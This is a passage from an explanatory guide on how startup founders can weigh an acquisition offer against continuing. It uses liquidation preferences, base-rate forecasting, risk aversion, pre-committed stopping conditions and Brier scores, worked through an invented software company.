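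The investors' preferences came to $57.9 million, which would have left $2.1 million for ordinary shareholders. But the board had promised managers a bonus for completing a sale, and the first $7.8 million went to them. The investors received $52.2 million and the ordinary shareholders received nothing. Laster criticised how the board had handled the sale, but found the result fair because the ordinary shares had been worth nothing under the company's business plan.

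Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Approves Merger of Distressed Company That Nets Zero to Common Stockholders* (2024) describes a similar outcome at Akademos, and the Delaware Supreme Court later upheld the ruling. A founder who objects to such a sale therefore needs good evidence that the ordinary shares would be worth something if the company continued, and rising revenue alone may not be enough.

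### Selling some of the shares

Suppose a founder has $300,000 and an offer that would bring in $3 million after tax. Continuing would give a 40% chance of $20 million and otherwise nothing. That is $8 million on average, but at a risk aversion of 1 it is worth only about $1.3 million to this founder, who should therefore sell. A founder who can sell a few shares and keep running the company may no longer need to sell all of it.

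If an investor bought a fifth of the founder's shares for $1.2 million after tax, the founder would have $1.5 million and a 40% chance of another $16 million. Together these would be worth as much as a certain $4 million, compared with $3.3 million after selling the company. Continuing would then be the better choice, although the company's prospects are the same.

The $1.2 million is a quarter less than those shares are worth on average, and a cautious founder could accept a much bigger discount. In Hall and Woodward's main case, which assumes a risk aversion of 2, a founder would value a small claim on next year's exit at 9 to 22 cents per dollar of its average payout.

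Few founders get the chance to sell some of their shares early on. Carta's *Tender-offer activity reaches a four-year high* (2026) counts 71 tender offers, which are organised sales open to a group of shareholders, in the first half of 2026. They were worth about $3 billion, three times as much as a year earlier. Nearly 70% were at companies that had reached Series C or later. Private deals are also concentrated in a small number of companies. The VC Corner reports that 20 companies accounted for 81% of the trading value on Hiive, a marketplace for private shares, in early 2026.

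Share prices depend on when the company last raised money. According to The VC Corner, shares in companies that last raised in 2021 sold for about 60% less than the price in that round, while shares in companies that last raised in 2025 sold for 1% less. Founders can usually sell only 10% to 20% of their holding. The shares have no natural buyer or established price, and contracts often restrict sales, according to Farrell Fritz's *Off the Table*.

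Investors have reasons both for and against letting founders sell some of their shares. Sifted argues that a partial sale encourages a founder to aim for the largest outcome instead of a quick, moderate one, which suits a fund that depends on a few huge successes. Hall and Woodward argue that investors deliberately keep founders short of cash, because a founder who still needs the money has more reason to make the company succeed. A founder offered a partial sale should still check whether the remaining shares justify staying.

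### Comparing the offer with continuing

Founders who sell later may need a much higher price to be equally well off. In the first example, a $20 million sale leaves founders and staff $15 million. Suppose the company first raises another $15 million for 20% of its shares, again with a 1× non-participating preference. Preferences would then total $20 million, so the company would have to sell for $35 million to leave founders and staff the same $15 million.

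A founder can compare an offer with continuing as follows:

1. Ask the company's lawyer what each shareholder would receive at the offered price, and at prices a quarter lower and higher. Then work out the founder's own amount after tax.
2. Separate the cash due on completion from later payments and shares in the buyer. Reduce the uncertain parts by the chance of not receiving them, and treat any payment for staying partly as salary.
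3. List the ways continuing could end, including a shutdown, with a chance and an after-tax payoff for each. Use the record of similar companies for the chances, and include the preferences and dilution from any further rounds.
4. Include the pay and savings the founder would give up by continuing, as in the break-even rule for one more stage.
5. Work out the certainty equivalent of continuing at risk aversions of 1 and 2, once with savings alone and once with future pay included. If all four results favour the same choice, the exact assumptions don't matter.
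6. Put a yearly value on independence, and count any years the founder would have to work for the buyer.
7. Ask what each investor would receive at this price and when their fund has to return its money, before giving weight to their advice.
8. Find out whether the buyer would pay more, whether the investors would give up part of their preference, and whether a partial sale is possible.
9. Allow for the chance that the deal falls through, and don't assume that the same offer will still be available next year.

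## A forecast and decision worked through with numbers

This example uses an invented company that sells business software. It had its first revenue three years ago and now has $400,000 in ARR, growing by 60% a year. Investors paid $2 million for 20% of the shares, with a 1× non-participating preference. The two founders hold 36% each and the staff hold 8%. The founders plan to reach $1 million of ARR in two years, but a larger firm has just offered $4 million for the whole company.

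Only a few of the numbers in the decision come from records of other companies.

| Number | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Companies reaching $1 million within three years, and within five | 13.4% and 25.1% | Data on ChartMogul's customers |
| Likelihood ratio for this company's revenue and growth | 4 | Assumption |
| Companies at $1 million that go on to $10 million | 20% | Assumption, close to the 21% in ChartMogul's data |
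| Each founder's payoff if the company reaches $10 million | $8 million | Assumption |
| Payoff if it reaches $1 million but not $10 million | $0.8 million | Assumption |
| Payoff if it misses $1 million | Nothing | Assumption |
| Pay each founder forgoes by staying | $100,000 a year | Assumption |

All the payoffs are before tax.

### The forecast

By Poyar's figures, 86.6% of companies are still below $1 million in revenue after three years, and 11.7% of the original group reach it in the next two. The starting rate for a company still below $1 million is therefore 11.7 / 86.6, or 13.5%. The companies below $1 million include some with almost no revenue and probably some that have closed. If a third of the companies below $1 million had closed, the rate among the rest would be about 20%.

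A company with $400,000 in revenue should do better than the group. A likelihood ratio of 4 would be right if, say, 40% of the companies that reach $1 million in years four and five were in about this position at year three, compared with 10% of those that don't. Bayes' rule then raises the odds from 0.156 to 0.625, a 38% chance. The ratio of 4 is above the limit of 3 suggested earlier, but that limit was for a reference class already matched to the company's revenue, which this one isn't.

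Still, nobody has measured the ratio. Small companies also often grow much faster than established ones, so 60% growth is less impressive than a comparison with the 22% median in SaaS Capital's 2026 survey suggests.

ChartMogul's growth figures allow a rough check of the plan, which needs 58% growth two years running. If the company keeps 43% of its growth rate each year, which is the median, it will have about $560,000 at the end of year five. If it keeps 80%, at the edge of the top quarter, it will have about $820,000, which is still below the plan's target.

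Growth speeds up at a few companies, so the next step is to estimate how many would reach $1 million. The table shows how fast companies that grew by 50–74% in 2024 grew in 2025. It also gives the growth a company would need the year after to reach $1 million, and how often companies with that record achieved it. The last column assumes growth rates are spread evenly within each bracket, and its first and last entries are partly guesses.

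| Growth in year four | Share of companies | Growth needed in year five | Chance of achieving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 46% | Over 100% | 1% |
| 25–49% | 25% | About 82% | 6% |
| 50–74% | 17% | About 54% | 27% |
| 75–99% | 8% | About 34% | 50% |
| 100% or more | 5% | About 10% or less | 80% |

Multiplying across and adding up gives about one in seven, barely above the 13.5% for the whole group. That seems too low for a company already at $400,000. The growth figures are probably too low, because they come from a poor year and include much larger companies. But ChartMogul's milestone rates are probably too high, because they miss companies that failed early. The true chance is probably between one in seven and 38%, so the founders should also repeat the calculation with a ratio of 2.

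### Selling or continuing

In a $4 million sale, the investors take their $2 million preference, because 20% of the price is only $0.8 million. Each founder gets 36/80 of the remaining $2 million, or $0.9 million. If the buyer paid $4.5 million, each founder would get $1.125 million.

If the founders continue and reach $1 million of ARR, each can expect 0.2 × $8 million + 0.8 × $0.8 million, or $2.24 million. A 38% chance of that is worth about $0.86 million on average, slightly less than the offer.

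Real sale prices give some support to these payoffs. *SaaS Valuation Multiples* (Drazdou, 2026), from a firm that advises owners on selling, covers 543 acquisitions of subscription-software companies since 2015. The median price was 3.3 times yearly revenue for deals under $5 million and 3.0 times for deals of $20 million to $50 million. At 3.0 times, a company with $10 million in yearly revenue would sell for $30 million, and a founder whose stake had shrunk from 36% to 28.8% in one more funding round would receive about $8.6 million.

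The same figures make the present offer look very good. It is 10 times ARR, and more than 12 times the revenue the company collected over the past year. At an ordinary multiple of 3.3 times ARR, the company would sell for $1.3 million and the investors would take all of it. If it grew to $1 million of ARR over two years, as planned, and then sold at the same multiple, each founder would receive about $0.59 million, which is less than they would get from the present offer. The founders should check that the $4 million would be paid in cash on completion and, if so, consider the offer seriously.

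Continuing can beat the offer only if the company has a fair chance of becoming much larger. About 70% of the $0.86 million comes from the less than 8% chance of reaching $10 million of ARR. Getting there by year ten would take growth of 58% a year for seven years. The company is growing by about 4% a month, and even the companies in Poyar's data that later stalled were growing about twice as fast when they passed $1 million. Growth at that moment is inflated, but the comparison still suggests that 20% may be too high.

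### The assumption that decides it

This table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the average payoff from continuing, compared with the $0.9 million from selling.

| Assumption | Value used | Average if halved | Average if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | $0.53 million | $1.24 million |
| Share going on to $10 million | 20% | $0.58 million | $1.42 million |
| Payoff at $10 million | $8 million | $0.55 million | $1.48 million |
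| Payoff between $1 million and $10 million | $0.8 million | $0.74 million | $1.11 million |

Doubling any of the four inputs makes continuing better than selling on average. The likelihood ratio matters most because it is the least certain. It could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 8, while the other three inputs have some data behind them. Continuing beats the sale on average only if the ratio is above 4.3, which corresponds to a 40% chance of reaching $1 million. If we also subtract $200,000 for two years of forgone pay, the ratio has to be above about 6. The growth figures point to a ratio well below 4.

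The figures so far are for a founder who doesn't mind risk. The next table gives the certainty equivalent of continuing at a risk aversion of 1, for a founder with $300,000 in savings and for one whose savings and future pay total $2 million. These values exclude forgone pay.

| Likelihood ratio | Chance of $1 million by year five | Average payoff | Worth with $300,000 | Worth with $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
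| 1 | 13.5% | $0.30 million | $0.08 million | $0.17 million |
| 2 | 24% | $0.53 million | $0.15 million | $0.30 million |
| 4 | 38% | $0.86 million | $0.28 million | $0.51 million |
| 8 | 56% | $1.24 million | $0.47 million | $0.78 million |

Every figure in the last two columns is below $0.9 million. Even with a ratio of 8, a founder would need about $4 million of other wealth for continuing to be the better choice. Most founders in this position should therefore sell, even if they don't know which ratio is right.

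### Writing the forecast down

If the founders refuse the offer anyway, perhaps because they are richer than most or strongly dislike the buyer, they should write down what they expect to happen. On 1 January 2027, their main forecast might be "There is a 38% chance that ARR on 31 December 2028, calculated as that month's subscription revenue times 12, will be at least $1 million." They should record the starting rate and the likelihood ratio in the same note so they can later see which number was wrong.

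The note also needs stopping conditions. Wharton's *It's Not You—It's Your Goals* (2023), based on a book by the former poker professional Annie Duke, recommends setting dates to redo the cost-benefit analysis and listing "kill criteria" in advance. In First Round Review's *Grit or Quit?*, Duke suggests wording these criteria as "states and dates", so that the founder quits if the company hasn't reached a given state by a given date.

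| Date | Condition | What the founders will do |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2027 | Fewer than ten sales meetings with strangers that month | Change how the company finds customers |
| 30 June 2027 | ARR below $450,000 | Look for a buyer for three months, then close |
| 31 December 2027 | ARR below $550,000 | The same |
| Any month-end | Under six months of cash and no signed funding | The same |

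At 60% growth, ARR would be about $506,000 by the end of June. With the typical slowdown it would be $449,000, so $450,000 roughly separates the two cases. A company with $550,000 in December would need to grow by 82% in the final year, and its chance of doing so is about 6% according to the growth table.

The February condition follows Duke's advice to look for early signs. A sale may take six months to close, but a better sales effort should bring in more meetings within a month or so. Duke also tells founders to tackle the hardest part first, because easy work creates an illusion of progress. If this company's customers have mostly come through the founders' contacts, the hard part is selling to strangers, so only meetings with strangers count.

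Founders who choose their own stopping conditions may not keep to them. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin ran experiments in which senior executives decided whether to drop a failing product. Committing at launch to a rule they had written themselves did little to stop them continuing. Committing to a predetermined rule or handing the decision to someone new worked better, but neither completely removed the bias towards continuing.

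A rule can backfire after a near miss. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) gave 128 business students a case about a valve whose market share had slipped to 23.75%. Students who had been told that the share must be at least 25% thought the product was doing less badly than the other students did, and were more likely to keep it going. These were classroom decisions that put no one's savings at risk, and the study tested only a narrow miss. But a founder looking at $445,000 in June would face the same temptation to continue.

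The founders could therefore ask an outsider with no shares in the company to set the thresholds and report the result. The note should say that $449,000 counts as a miss.

### Six months without growth

On 30 June 2027, ARR is still $400,000. Suppose the founders estimate that a half-year without growth happens to 5% of the companies that reach $1 million by year five and 30% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is 5/30, or one sixth, so the odds of reaching $1 million fall from 0.625 to 0.104 and the chance from 38% to about 9%. If the founders had started from a ratio of 2, the chance would now be about 5%.

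The company would have to grow at 84% a year for the next eighteen months, so a figure this low is believable. The time of year doesn't explain much either. ChartMogul found that the first quarter is usually the best for subscription software and the fourth the slowest, so a flat July to December would have been slightly weaker evidence.

The $0.9 million offer is gone and no longer affects the decision. Another eighteen months would cost each founder $150,000 in forgone pay, and a 9% chance of $2.24 million is worth about $210,000 on average, so a founder who doesn't mind risk could still justify staying. But at a risk aversion of 1, that chance is worth only about $50,000 to a founder with $300,000, and $115,000 to one with $2 million. The founders should do what they wrote down in January. An ordinary sale would probably pay them nothing for their shares, but it might save some jobs or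 earn the founders a bonus from the investors.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score measures how accurate a set of probabilities turned out to be. For a yes-or-no forecast, it is:

(forecast − result)²

The result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and the score for several forecasts is the average of their individual scores. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains this common version, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 1. Brier's original version, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), also adds the squared error for "no", so its scores are twice as large.

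Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that forecasters couldn't improve by saying something they didn't believe. A founder who believes the chance is 38% and writes 38% can expect a score of about 0.24. Writing 80% to sound confident would worsen the expected score to 0.41, and writing 0% to look hard-headed would worsen it to 0.38.

The forecast of reaching $1 million is of little use for scoring because it produces only one result after two years. If the company misses, the 38% forecast scores 0.14 and the starting rate of 13.5% scores 0.02. If it succeeds, they score 0.38 and 0.75. Neither result would show which forecast was better, since a miss was likely under both. The founders can learn sooner from forecasts over shorter periods.

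| Forecast written on 1 January 2027 | Chance | Happened? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest customer renews by 31 March | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| At least ten sales meetings with strangers in February | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| A salesperson starts by 30 April | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| ARR is at least $450,000 on 30 June | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Cash is at least $600,000 on 30 June | 75% | Yes | 0.06 |

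The founders' average Brier score is 0.19. They can compare it with the score for forecasting 60% for every event, since three of the five happened. That score is 0.24, so the founders did about 20% better. Forecasters call this proportional improvement the Brier skill score. The comparison is a little unfair to the founders because nobody knew in January that 60% of the events would happen.

NOAA, the American weather agency, warns against comparing Brier scores from different samples, because some events are easier to predict than others. A founder who forecasts only disasters that happen 5% of the time can score under 0.05 without any skill by writing 5% every time. The two founders should therefore forecast the same events separately before they compare answers. Five forecasts are far too few to tell who is better, but after fifty or so they could check whether the things they call 80%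 likely happen about 80% of the time.

### Common errors

| Error | How it would show here | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the plan as the forecast | The founders budget for $1 million in two years | A typical slowdown leads to about $560,000 |
| Starting from the wrong rate | They use 25.1%, although the company has already spent three years below $1 million | The forecast is 57% instead of 38% |
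| Counting evidence twice | They add a ratio of 2 because an investor admires their growth | The forecast is 56% |
| Ignoring the preference | Each founder expects 36% of $4 million | $1.44 million instead of $0.9 million |
| Applying today's offer to a later sale | They value $1 million of ARR at 10 times | $3.6 million each instead of about $0.6 million |
| Counting past costs | They refuse to "waste" three years and $2 million | They reject a good offer |
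| Moving the threshold | They call $445,000 in June close enough | The stopping condition never applies |

Using the wrong starting rate, counting growth twice or assuming another buyer will pay 10 times ARR would each make continuing look better on average than selling. Ignoring the preference makes selling look better than it is, and the founder may accept the offer expecting half a million dollars more than they will receive.

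Another error is to judge the decision by its result. If the founders refuse the offer and the company passes $1 million in 2028, they will probably feel they were right. But they had forecast a 38% chance of that, and they would still need a sale at an above-average multiple, or several more years of fast growth, to end up with more than the buyer offered.
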